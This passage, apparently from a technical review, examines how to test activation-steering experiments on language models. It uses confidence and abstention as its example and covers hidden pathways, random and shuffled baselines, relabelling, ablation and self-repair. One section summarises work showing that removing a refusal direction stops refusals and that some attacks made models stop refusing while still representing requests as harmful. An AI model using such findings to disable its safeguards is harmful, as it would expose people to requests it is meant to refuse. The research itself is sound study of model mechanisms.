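Steering turns both B states into A, as the experimenter hoped. But B1 changes class only because of unit 3, which is zero on every natural input. An experimenter who recorded only the outputs would count this change as a success.

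Grant and colleagues then moved the steered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. Unit 3's activation fell to zero and the network no longer classified the state as A, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused the change. This test is too strict, because the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of A1 and A2, and the network does not classify that average as A either. The same correction also cancels the change in B2, which went through unit 1, which is naturally active in A1.

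Limiting the size of the push works better in this example. The dot product v · h lies between −0.5 and 0.5 for all four natural states. Steering takes it to 0.25 for B2, which is within that range, and to 0.75 for B1, which is outside it. If the experimenter stops pushing B1 when the dot product reaches 0.5, unit 3 stays at zero and B1 remains in class B, while B2 still changes class.

Divergence can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extension of the example, the steered B1 state produces the expected class A in one context, but in another it produces a third class that the context alone would not have produced. A confidence vector that has the expected effect on trivia questions could likewise have unexpected effects on other prompts.

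Grant and colleagues propose a remedy for methods that learn a direction. For each intervention, they average natural activations that already have the feature values the intervention should produce. During training, they penalise the altered activation's distance from that average. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced divergence without making the intervention less accurate. In a synthetic task, the penalty cut measured divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions transferred better to classes they were not trained on. But the penalty reduces harmless and pernicious divergence alike, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway.

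### The dispute over interpretability illusions

An earlier dispute concerned activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another. In the one-dimensional version, they copy only the value along one direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that this kind of patching can succeed along a direction the model does not use. Such a direction combines a "disconnected" part, which differs between the two runs but cannot affect the output, with a "dormant" part, which could affect the output but hardly varies.

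Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. It computes the hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs 2 × (second value) + (third value). The first value is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. Suppose the input is 1 and the researcher patches from a run with input 5 along the direction that combines the first two values equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. The third value is unchanged, yet the result makes it look as if the network stores its input along the patched direction.

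They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small with sentences that first name two people, such as Mary and John, and then end with "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They searched for a direction that encodes the order of the names. Patching along a direction learned in the feed-forward part of one layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. After they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the patch reduced the preference by only 13.5%. Replacing the layer's whole feed-forward activation slightly strengthened the preference.

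*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the term "illusion". Wu and colleagues apply the same test to the third hidden value in the copying network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the genuine carrier. Removing its disconnected part leaves only 20% of the effect, so the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5, and the test rejects the correct answer. They argue more generally that natural activations vary partly in directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction will often have a disconnected part.

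Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The feed-forward patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also object to a factual recall experiment in which each direction was learned from a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair.

Wu and colleagues are right that the test can reject a faithful direction, but their objection to the GPT-2 result depends on counting changed answers. Makelov and colleagues measured shifts in preference instead, because several parts of the model contribute to the same decision. The whole-layer result also counts against Wu and colleagues' reply. If replacing one direction weakens the preference but replacing everything in the layer does not, the patch has probably separated effects that normally cancel.

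Both groups found a much more effective direction in the residual stream, where patching changed the predicted name in 70% to 75% of cases. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the problem because everything computed earlier at a token position has to pass through it. Confidence experiments steer there, which is reassuring, but they usually add a vector instead of copying a value. Copying a value along a purely dormant direction does nothing, because the two runs have nearly the same value, but adding a vector along it can change the output. Subtracting averages gives some protection, since a direction that hardly varies contributes almost nothing to the difference. A vector that researchers optimise for its effect on abstention lacks this protection.

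### Planted pathways

In a real model, nobody knows which successful interventions used a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, to create cases where the answer was known. The models had to choose "is" or "are" after a noun phrase, and "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that".

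Each planted unit responds to one direction in a later layer's input, and its threshold is above the highest value that any test prompt produces. The units therefore stay inactive on ordinary test prompts and don't change the model's answers, but an intervention can activate them. Liu and Chen ran each intervention with the units' pathways enabled and disabled. They counted an intervention as a success by the wrong mechanism if it produced the intended answer only with the pathways enabled.

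Their detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, does not use this label. It records the range of each later neuron in natural runs that end in the same answer, then repeats the intervention while holding every neuron within its range:

contribution = (margin lost when neurons are held in range) / (typical natural margin)

The margin is the difference between the two answers' logits. An intervention might give a margin of 4, which falls to 1 when the neurons are held in range. If a typical natural margin is 3, the contribution is 1.

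When the planted pathway drove individual neurons outside their usual range, the detector distinguished wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00. In the hardest cases, every neuron stayed within its usual range and only the combination was unnatural, as in the two-feature sketch. In these cases, the AUROC fell to 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. A variant of the detector that first moves the later activity towards similar natural runs raised the AUROC to 0.73 to 0.85 in most of those tests, but only to 0.48 on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

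Measuring only how far the altered activation lies from natural ones worked badly. Two such measures, including one that Grant and colleagues used, scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change to the activation alter the answer. A small distance therefore does not prove that an intervention worked through the normal mechanism.

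In the same models without planted pathways, they added differences between averages at up to five times their natural size. At most 0.2% of the successes depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. This was their closest test to confidence steering, and it suggests that such vectors seldom need hidden pathways that drive neurons out of range. But the check would miss hidden pathways that keep neurons in range. In a control with planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that drove neurons out of range but at most 2.6% of those that kept them in range.

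The detector also checks only feed-forward neurons at the final token, so it misses hidden pathways that run through attention or other positions. In an abstention experiment, it would compare a steered abstention with natural ones. If a disrupted state activated the model's ordinary abstention mechanism, every neuron could be within the range seen in natural abstentions, and the intervention would pass.

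### Abstention as a response to disruption

There are good reasons to expect disruption to cause abstention. The prompt in the Gemma 3 experiment told the model to choose option 5 if it saw no clearly correct answer, and steering that disrupted its comparison of the options could leave it without one. Disruption may also return a model to its default behavior. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer unless its known-answer features are active, so disrupting those features could produce a refusal. Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer by default, so similar disruption would more likely produce wrong answers.

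Disruption of this kind cannot explain why the high-confidence push made Gemma 3 abstain less. But it could exaggerate the effect of pushing towards low confidence, and comparing the two directions gives a rough estimate of how much. Let s be the effect of the direction and d the effect of disruption, both in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the abstention rate. Then

change under the low-confidence push = d + s

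change under the high-confidence push = d − s

and d is the average of the two changes. Suppose a model abstains on 15% of questions without steering, 45% under the low-confidence push and 10% under the high-confidence push. The changes in log-odds are +1.53 and −0.46, so s is 1.00 and d is 0.54. If there had been no disruption and s had been 1.53, the high-confidence push would have lowered abstention to about 4%.

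Kumaran found a similar asymmetry in Gemma 4, which could come from disruption or from an abstention rate that was already low. Log-odds partly correct for a low rate because they stretch differences near zero, so an asymmetry that remained in log-odds would point to disruption. The calculation assumes that the confidence effect is equally strong in both directions, which may not be true.

### Doses that differ by a factor of thirty or more

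Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 by adding a vector with 1.5% to 6% of the residual stream's length, whereas Ferrando and colleagues used about 200% in Gemma 2. If the added vector is at right angles to the activation, adding 6% of the activation's length turns it by about 3 degrees, and adding 200% turns it by about 63 degrees.

The larger push also weakens everything else in the residual stream. The model rescales the stream before each layer, so the original content reaches the next layer at 1/√(1 + 2²), or 45%, of its usual strength, compared with 99.8% under a 6% push. A refusal under the larger push could therefore result partly from the loss of other information.

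A push that is a small percentage of an activation's length can still produce a state the model would not reach by itself. If activations varied equally around zero in 5,000 independent directions, one standard deviation along any of them would be only 1.4% of the typical length, and a 6% push would be more than four standard deviations. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so researchers have to measure the spread along the direction they steer.

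Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B where Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to the model, was born, and steered with the unknown latent at increasing strengths. Without steering, the model answered "Berlin, Germany". It first refused at a coefficient of 200, about half the lowest value in the main experiment. At 500, within the range used in that experiment, it began describing him as a soccer player instead of refusing. From 700 upwards, most replies opened with stray characters or fragments of words. This is only one question, but it suggests that weaker steering might have been enough to cause refusal and that the chosen range was not far below the point where the text broke down.

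### Checks on a confidence push

The most direct check is to measure where unsteered trials lie along the direction and keep steered trials within that range. If u is the unit direction and r the activation, the trial's position is p = r · u, and the experimenter can move it to a chosen value p* with

r′ = r + (p* − p)u

Adding a constant to an activation raises it further on trials where it is already high. Keeping the activation within its natural range avoids this and can produce very different results from ordinary steering, as it did when Che and Li applied this limit to the unknown latent. This limit does not detect unnatural combinations of features, so researchers should also examine features that normally vary with confidence, such as the strength of the leading answer.

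*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) varies the steering strength from token to token to bring the activations closer to those that a prompt produces. A confidence experiment could use this method to copy the changes that a natural prompt causes. But if the prompt is an instruction to be cautious, the copied changes might include a tendency to abstain as well as lower confidence.

A dose-response curve shows whether the effect begins at small, natural doses or only at extreme ones. A sudden jump at a high dose would suggest the push had crossed a threshold, as unit 3 did in the synthetic network. In Gemma 3, steering strength and abstention had a correlation of −0.99 across the doses tested, which is evidence against such a jump. A smooth curve could still have a first-order explanation, because a direct push on the abstain option would also grow steadily with the dose.

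Researchers can also take p* from a real trial. The value along the direction is then natural, but its combination with the rest of the activation may not be. Copying the whole activation from the other trial avoids this problem at the chosen position and layer, but it also brings in that trial's question and answer. A good compromise would be to copy from a trial with the same question and the options in a different order, since Kumaran and colleagues report that the order affects both accuracy and confidence. If the model's chosen answer stays at option 2, the other three options can appear in six orders, which gives natural activations for the same question and answer number but with different confidence. This would avoid the off-distribution problem, though the strength of the evidence for each answer could still differ.

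Finally, researchers should look for damage on tasks unrelated to confidence, such as arithmetic, grammar or predicting ordinary text. The multiple-choice format can hide damage because the analysis considers only the probabilities of the option numbers. Reporting the total probability of all five numbers would show whether the model had begun to favour some other output. Each of Kumaran and colleagues' questions also includes an unrelated wrong answer, such as "Golden Gate" for the recipient of an award. If a steered model chose these answers more often when it had to answer, steering would have damaged more than its confidence. A clean result would apply only to the prompts tested because, as Grant and colleagues point out, nobody can check every context in which a hidden effect might appear.

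## Random directions and stronger comparison directions

Even a push that stays within the model's natural range might change the abstention rate only because any push of that size would. A random-direction baseline tests this. The researcher draws random directions, scales each to the length of the confidence vector, adds it at the same layer and token position, and compares the resulting abstention rates with the confidence vector's.

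Random directions can change behaviour, so the check is worth making. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered OLMo, an open-weight model, towards and away from social events in stories. A single random direction lowered the rate of social events by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at the next. These drops were about a quarter the size of the apparent effect of steering away from social events.

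Comparing the vector with its reverse gives some of the same information. Kumaran and colleagues report that Gemma 3 abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering. Relative to that baseline, their strongest pushes towards low and high confidence changed the log-odds of abstaining by +1.62 and −1.65. These changes nearly cancel, so any effect that every push has regardless of direction would be very small. They do not show how large an effect a random direction and its reverse would usually have.

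### What random directions miss

In a space with n dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction averages zero, with a standard deviation of

1 / √n

In 5,000 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one is typically about 0.014 in size, and the chance of it exceeding 0.1 is less than one in a trillion. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026), an audit of steering experiments, measured the same typical value with 320 random directions in Qwen3-14B.

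If the confidence vector has a cosine of 0.3 with a direction that raises the score of the abstain option, it pushes about 21 times as far along that direction as a typical random vector of equal length. The same arithmetic applies to difficulty and familiarity. All of these explanations, as well as self-monitoring, predict that the confidence vector will have a larger effect than the random directions, so that result can't distinguish between them. It is evidence only against explanations in which the direction of the push doesn't matter.

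Averaging the effects of many random directions estimates the effect of disrupting the model, whatever the direction. A direction and its reverse are equally likely to be drawn, so effects that change sign with the direction cancel out. Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Their random directions produced, on average, 26.5% of the steering vector's effect, so disruption alone was enough to make the model somewhat less sycophantic.

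### How many random directions are enough

If B random directions serve as the baseline, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random directions with at least as large an effect) / (B + 1)

If the confidence vector were just another random draw, each of the B + 1 directions would be equally likely to have the largest effect, so the confidence vector would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). This is the smallest possible p-value. It is 1/11, or 0.091, with 10 draws, as in the entity study on Gemma 2, and 1/21, or 0.048, with 20 draws. With one draw, as in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, it is 0.5.

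Running more questions makes the estimate of each direction's effect more precise, so a researcher can establish that the confidence vector beats one particular random direction. The researcher still would not know how often another random direction would have done as well.

Testing several kinds of comparison direction increases the number of draws needed from each kind. Luo and colleagues used three kinds and a significance level of 0.01. Their correction for multiple tests multiplies the smallest p-value by three, so with 100 draws of each kind the corrected value could be no lower than 3/101, or about 0.030. They needed at least 299 draws of each kind and used 320. That many draws is practical for a multiple-choice abstention test, since the model produces only one token per question.

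### A ladder of comparisons

Stronger comparison directions have more in common with the confidence vector.

| Comparison direction | What it shares with the confidence vector | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Equal length | Length | Whether any push of that length has the effect |
| Matched covariance | The natural spread of activations | Whether any push along commonly used directions has it |
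| Shuffled labels | The trials and the averaging | Whether the way trials were sorted matters |
| Equal disruption | The amount of change in unrelated outputs | Whether general damage has the effect |
| Rival feature | The method of construction | Whether difficulty, familiarity or another named feature has it |

Covariance matters because activations vary far more along some directions than others. Suppose 50 of 5,000 dimensions have a standard deviation of 10 and the rest have a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary random direction has about 1% of its squared length in those 50 dimensions, but natural activations have about half of their variance there. A direction drawn with the natural covariance would have a typical cosine of 0.10 with a feature in those dimensions, seven times that of an ordinary random direction.

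*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposes baselines of this kind and warns against using directions that run from the current activation towards another one. These directions include the negative of the current activation, so moving along them removes some of what was already there. They changed GPT-2's output more than directions without that component did.

Luo and colleagues drew another set of random directions from the eight dimensions along which activations varied most. The typical cosine between these directions and the steering vector was 0.34. It would have been 1/√8, or about 0.35, if the vector had lain entirely in those dimensions, so they must have contained roughly nine-tenths of its squared length. The vector's effect, 4.23 on their scale, was still larger than that of all 320 draws, but by a smaller margin. The 95th percentile of the comparison effects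 was 3.84, up from 2.35 for ordinary random directions.

### Shuffled labels

A shuffled-label control repeats the construction of the steering vector with the sorting scrambled. If researchers built the vector from n pairs of activations with differences dᵢ, they reverse each pair with probability one half:

v_shuffled = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ, where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 at random

They then rescale the result to the original length. This looks like a strict test because the examples and the averaging stay the same and only the labels lose their meaning.

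The shuffled vector is a flawed control because it often still points along the original vector, forwards or backwards. In the extreme case where every difference is parallel to one direction u, any combination of signs that doesn't cancel completely gives a multiple of u, and rescaling restores it to full length. The control gets worse as the pairs become more consistent. Adding more pairs doesn't help, because the whole shuffled vector shrinks along with its component on u, and rescaling undoes both.

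Luo and colleagues measured how much of the target direction remains in shuffled vectors. Across 320 shuffled vectors, the cosine with the steering vector had a standard deviation of 0.577, about 40 times that for random directions, and 25.3% of the vectors had a cosine above 0.5. The effect of a shuffled vector closely followed its cosine, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Four of the 320 had a larger effect than the steering vector, giving p = 5/321, or 0.016, which missed the threshold of 0.01. All four had cosines above 0.80, so the steering vector failed the test because of comparison directions that were very similar to it. In 21 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the standard deviation of the cosine ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

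In a larger study, *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination. Raj chose strengths that kept the loss on three general benchmarks within a limit, which gave 109 distinct combinations of model, behaviour, layer and strength. On new questions, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average. The average effect was close to zero for random directions, shuffled-label directions and directions matched for disruption.

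Those averages are weaker evidence than they seem, because random and shuffled directions are as likely to point backwards as forwards. Their effects would average out even if individual directions had strong ones. Comparing the effects at each point is more useful. The steering vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its 20 random directions at 105 of the 109 points, but exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its 20 shuffled directions at only 79. In Llama 3.1, the shares were 91% and 53%. Retained alignment of the kind Luo and colleagues measured would produce this gap. Raj rightly treats the percentiles as descriptive, because 20 draws are too few to locate a 97.5th percentile.

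Shuffling the high-confidence and low-confidence labels breaks their link with confidence, but also with difficulty, familiarity and everything else that varies with confidence. If the real confidence vector has a larger effect than the shuffled-label vector, the sorting mattered, but the control cannot show which of these properties caused the effect.

### Equal disruption of unrelated outputs

Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model very differently, because later layers ignore some directions and respond strongly to others. An equal-disruption control adjusts each vector's strength until it changes the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

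KL = Σ p ln(p/q)

where p is the probability of each possible next token without steering and q the probability with it. For small pushes, doubling the strength roughly quadruples the divergence. Luo and colleagues tuned every direction to a divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 on neutral prompts. Raj used 48 prompts about other behaviours, and the steering vector then exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its comparison directions at 92 of the 109 points.

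Directions partly aligned with the steering vector make stronger comparisons when they are scaled to cause the same disruption. In the sycophancy experiment, directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the steering vector produced 73% of its effect, and those with a cosine of about 0.5 produced 85%. If the unaligned part of such a direction does little, the experimenter has to scale up the whole direction to reach the same divergence, which also increases the component along the steering vector. The figures come from one behaviour at one layer and pool several kinds of direction, but they show that outperforming random directions establishes little. A difficulty direction with a cosine of 0.3 to the confidence vector might produce most of the confidence vector's effect.

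The control also does not detect a vector that directly changes the logit of the abstain option. Suppose a vector only adds 1 to the logit of that option's token, "5". On a question where the token has a probability of 0.27, the divergence is 0.11. On ordinary text where it has a probability of 0.001, the divergence is 0.0007, so the vector would appear almost harmless on unrelated prompts.

### Directions for each rival

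In the strongest comparison, the researcher builds a separate vector for each rival explanation. The researcher sorts trials by how often other models fail the question to get a difficulty vector, and by whether the model correctly answers other questions about the entity to get a familiarity vector. Everything else, including the layer, token position, subtraction and final length, stays the same as for the confidence vector. If steering along the difficulty vector changes abstention just as much, the original result doesn't favor confidence over difficulty as the explanation.

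However, a difficulty vector built from ordinary trials contains some confidence, just as the confidence vector contains some difficulty, so a strong effect of the difficulty vector is also ambiguous. Pairing trials helps here too. The trials in each pair should have equal difficulty when building the confidence vector and equal confidence when building the difficulty vector. Kumaran dealt with a similar overlap in Gemma 4 by subtracting the shared component of the verbal and log-probability vectors before steering with each.

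A comparison vector that pushes directly on the output can be computed from the model's gradients. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) calculated which small change in the activations would most increase the score of one answer letter over another, and averaged that direction over many prompts. At equal length, the averaged direction shifted the letters' probabilities by 0.417, about twice the 0.215 shift from the steering vector being tested. An abstention study could compute the same kind of direction for the score of "5" over the score of the leading answer.

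Another rival explanation, that steering strengthens whichever answer is already leading, also deserves a comparison vector. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, built a vector in a small Gemma 3 model that was supposed to favour correct answers on questions about social bias and safety. The vector favoured whichever answer the model already gave more probability, even when that answer was wrong, so it seems to have strengthened the model's existing preference.

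A confidence vector might also strengthen whichever option is already most probable, but this cannot explain the Gemma 3 result. The model always gave its most probable option, so abstention was the most probable option on the 28.2% of questions where it abstained without steering. Strengthening that option would have kept all of those abstentions, but steering towards high confidence removed most of them.

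### Selective in Llama but not in Qwen

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compares a steering vector with structured directions of the same length. Each prompt contained ten worked examples of a task with the answers scrambled, followed by a new query. The steering vector was an average of a few attention heads' outputs on unscrambled prompts and was meant to restore the task. In the table, a score of 1 equals the improvement from copying in the unscrambled prompt's activations at every remaining layer.

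| Direction added | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector for the task | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Unscrambled minus scrambled, same prompt | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Unscrambled minus scrambled, averaged over other prompts | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Steering vector for a different task | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random direction | 0.18 | −0.32 |

In Llama, only the intended vector worked. In Qwen, all three structured directions did at least as well as the intended one, while the random direction did much worse. An experimenter who had compared each intended vector only with a random direction would have concluded that both vectors were specific.

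Two of the three successful comparison directions in Qwen come from the same task as the steering vector, so one might expect them to help. The third, a vector for a different task, is the main evidence against specificity. Its 95% interval, 0.51 to 0.84, overlaps the intended vector's 0.38 to 0.72, so neither is clearly better. The pushes were also 77 times the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times in Llama, and at natural size the steering vectors did almost nothing. When pushes this large take activations off-distribution, comparison directions may have effects that a small confidence push would not. The difference between the models is still a good reason to run the comparisons in the model under study.

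### Moving the abstain option

Relabelling tests whether steering affects the meaning of an option or its label. Shih and colleagues let either of two arbitrary labels stand for the correct answer and kept the steering vector fixed. Let g₀ be the change that steering causes in the score of label 0 minus the score of label 1 when label 0 is correct, and g₁ the same change when label 1 is correct. Then

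S = (g₀ − g₁)/2

T = (g₀ + g₁)/2

S measures how strongly the effect follows the correct answer when that answer switches labels, and T measures how strongly the effect stays with the same label. S was −0.32 in Qwen and −0.25 in Llama, so steering moved both models slightly away from whichever label was correct. T was −1.09 in Qwen and 0.23 in Llama. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned labels on 93% of the pairs and Llama on 70%. S remained negative on pairs that the models solved under both label assignments, so the vectors were not carrying a general signal for the correct answer.

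A relabelling test of the Gemma 3 result would keep the published vector, swap option 5 (abstaining) with the answer at position 2, and change the abstention instruction to "choose '2'". Let g be the change in the difference between the logits of "5" and "2" (the first minus the second) under a push towards low confidence.

| What the push favours | g when abstaining is 5 | g when abstaining is 2 | S | T |
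|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining | +1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| The token "5" | +1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | +1.4 | −0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |

The unsteered model must also be able to choose the abstention option after it is moved. If the model rarely abstained when that option was number 2, a failure of steering there would be hard to interpret.

Gao and colleagues ran a much larger test of this kind. In their main dataset, a model judges whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting, and answers A, B or C. They built steering vectors under one assignment of letters to judgements and tested them under the other five. Most of the apparent control over moral judgement was control over which letter the model chose. With the original assignment, the average effect was 4.63. After relabelling, the effect on the old letters was still 3.00 to 4.13, while the effect on the intended judgements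 ranged from −0.97 to 2.18.

Replacing A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3 weakened the effect but did not remove it, so the effect did not depend on a single token. Printing the options in a different order showed that the letter's place in the alphabet mattered more than its row on the page. An abstention study should therefore vary an option's number and its row separately, for example by printing option 2 last.

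The same experiments suggest that a vector picks up the label when its activations are taken after the options. When Gao and colleagues instead took activations from the end of the scenario, before the model had read the options, the effect on the old letters fell from 0.218 to 0.004. Within the original vector, a component with 15.4% of the squared length carried 96.3% of that effect, so a vector can consist mostly of something else and still have its effect through the label. The Gemma 3 vector comes from the last token of the prompt, after the options and the instruction about "5", where this risk is greatest. However, its effect peaked at intermediate layers, and the letters mattered least at the shallowest depth that Gao and colleagues tested, halfway through the model.

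Their result also varied by task and model. On a dataset of everyday moral judgements, the effect followed meaning more than letters under all five new assignments. On a logical inference task, it followed meaning in Qwen but letters in three other models. We can't predict from these studies whether the effect would follow meaning or letters in Gemma 3.

If the abstention option were moved to position 2 and the steering effect moved with it, a push on the token "5" would no longer be a plausible explanation. A general tendency to abstain, difficulty, and familiarity would all remain plausible, since their effects should follow the option's meaning.

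A harder test is to remove the options, so that the model has to write "I don't know" in its own words. Results for a related behaviour, refusing requests, are not encouraging. Gao and colleagues found that published refusal vectors pushed the model strongly towards the refusing option in a two-choice test but did not increase refusal in free text. In Raj's study, steering away from refusal lowered the average refusal score in free text from 2.62 to 2.25 on a four-point scale, but steering towards refusal also lowered it slightly, to 2.51.

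## Ablation against addition: necessity and sufficiency

A confidence vector could steer a model more effectively than every comparison direction and still have no effect on the model's ordinary decisions, so researchers also ablate it.

### Three operations on a direction

Let h be an activation and d a direction. The dot product h·d is the activation's value along d. The three common interventions are

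addition: h′ = h + αd

projection removal: h′ = h − (h·d)d

mean ablation: h′ = h − (h·d)d + md

where m is the average value along d over many ordinary trials. Addition raises the value by α, projection removal sets it to zero, and mean ablation sets it to m. All three leave the rest of the activation alone.

Suppose the model has only two dimensions and d = (0.6, 0.8). The value along d averages 5 on high-confidence trials and 3 on low-confidence trials, so m is 4 if both kinds are equally common. The table starts from a low-confidence trial.

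| Intervention | Activation | Value along d |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 0) | 3 |
| Addition, α = 2 | (6.2, 1.6) | 5 |
| Projection removal | (3.2, −2.4) | 0 |
| Mean ablation, m = 4 | (5.6, 0.8) | 4 |

Ablation gives every trial the same value along d, so it can test whether the model uses variation along d to treat one question differently from another. Addition cannot test this, because it raises every value by the same amount and so preserves the differences between trials.

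The choice of constant matters too. In the example, zero lies well below the low-confidence average, so projection removal also pushes every trial towards low confidence. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put such interventions on a common scale. They pair each prompt with one of the opposite class, which here would mean pairing a high-confidence trial with a low-confidence one. The dose of an intervention that sets the value to v is

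λ = 2(midpoint of the pair − v) / (partner's value − own value)

A dose of 1 leaves the trial unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the difference between the two trials, and a dose of −1 gives the trial its partner's value. For a trial at 5 with a partner at 3, mean ablation is a dose of 0 and projection removal is a dose of −4. If abstention rises after projection removal, the experimenter may simply have steered the model hard towards low confidence.

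*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) warns that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a model's components. Mean ablation is gentler because, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, it deletes what varies between inputs and keeps what is constant. Resample ablation replaces a component's value with its value on another input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also considers replacing the value with a constant optimised to remove the information with as little other harm to the model as possible.

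### Four combinations of results

Addition tests whether a change along the direction is sufficient to produce the behaviour, while ablation tests whether the direction is necessary for the behaviour when the model runs normally.

| Addition changes abstention? | Ablation changes abstention? | What the results suggest | What else could explain them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model ordinarily uses something along the direction | The ablation damaged the model |
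| Yes | No | The direction is a lever that the model does not ordinarily use | A backup route carries the same information |
| No | Yes | The model needs the direction in combination with something else | The ablation damaged the model, or abstention was already at its limit before the addition |
| No | No | The direction plays no part in abstention | The layer or position was wrong, or the addition was too weak and a backup hid the ablation |

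The result in the third row could occur if a model answers only when a name is familiar and the evidence for an answer is strong. Raising familiarity would then change nothing on questions with weak evidence. Removing familiarity would make the model abstain on questions where both conditions had been met.

The two tests can also disagree because they act on different things. Raising Gemma's unknown latent within its natural range, only at the name, hardly affected abstention. The entity study's orthogonalised model refused much less, but orthogonalisation removed everything along the latent's direction, at every layer and position. The direction could therefore matter a good deal even if that latent contributes little to it.

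Much of the current practice goes back to Arditi, Obeso and colleagues' *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). In each of 13 chat models, they found a direction whose removal stopped most refusals of harmful requests and whose addition made the model refuse harmless ones. They called it "both necessary and sufficient" for refusal. They had chosen each direction from many candidates partly because it had both effects on a validation set. Their tests therefore show that such a direction exists, but not that a difference between averages will usually yield one.

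In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built 11 directions from different kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful, incomplete and unanswerable requests. The cosine similarities between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6. In Gemma 2 9B, adding any one of them made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones. But with the direction for safety refusals removed, the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Adding any one direction was therefore nearly sufficient to cause refusal, but the safety direction was not necessary for every refusal.

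A direction can also control a behaviour without representing the judgement behind it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, summarises experiments that separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal. Under some attacks, models stopped refusing but still represented the request as harmful. A direction for abstention could likewise be separate from the model's estimate of whether its answer is right. If so, showing that the direction is necessary and sufficient for abstention would not show that it represents that estimate.

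### Backup routes and self-repair

Ablation can miss a signal that the model uses. If the model stores its confidence at two token positions and can read either, deleting one copy may change nothing. Later layers can also compensate for the removed signal, an effect called self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for attention heads. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. They define

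self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 directly to a logit, but replacing the head's output with an unrelated one lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later computation made up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so the model did better without the head.

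Perhaps 30% of it came from the final normalisation step alone. Removing a head's output tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream, and LayerNorm then scales up the rest. In one head of a small model, on the tokens where that head mattered most, this amplification occurred on 91% of tokens after resample ablation, 99% after mean ablation and 100% after zero ablation. Zero ablation could even raise the correct logit when the head had been helping.

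Backup components can hide almost all of a component's importance. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) returned to the sentences about Mary and John in GPT-2 Small. Three attention heads help to write the right name, but ablating all three changed the model's margin of 2.57 in favour of that name by only 0.28, because eight backup heads took over. When the researchers ablated the backups as well, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects.

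Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model. To find backups, they therefore compare two ablations:

score = (effect of ablating a component after removing the main heads) − (effect of ablating it in the intact model)

This score identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.94, against 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact model. The AUROC fell to 0.40 when the heads removed were other sets of three that did similar damage. A confidence experiment could similarly hold the confidence direction at its mean and then look for other directions whose ablation has become more harmful.

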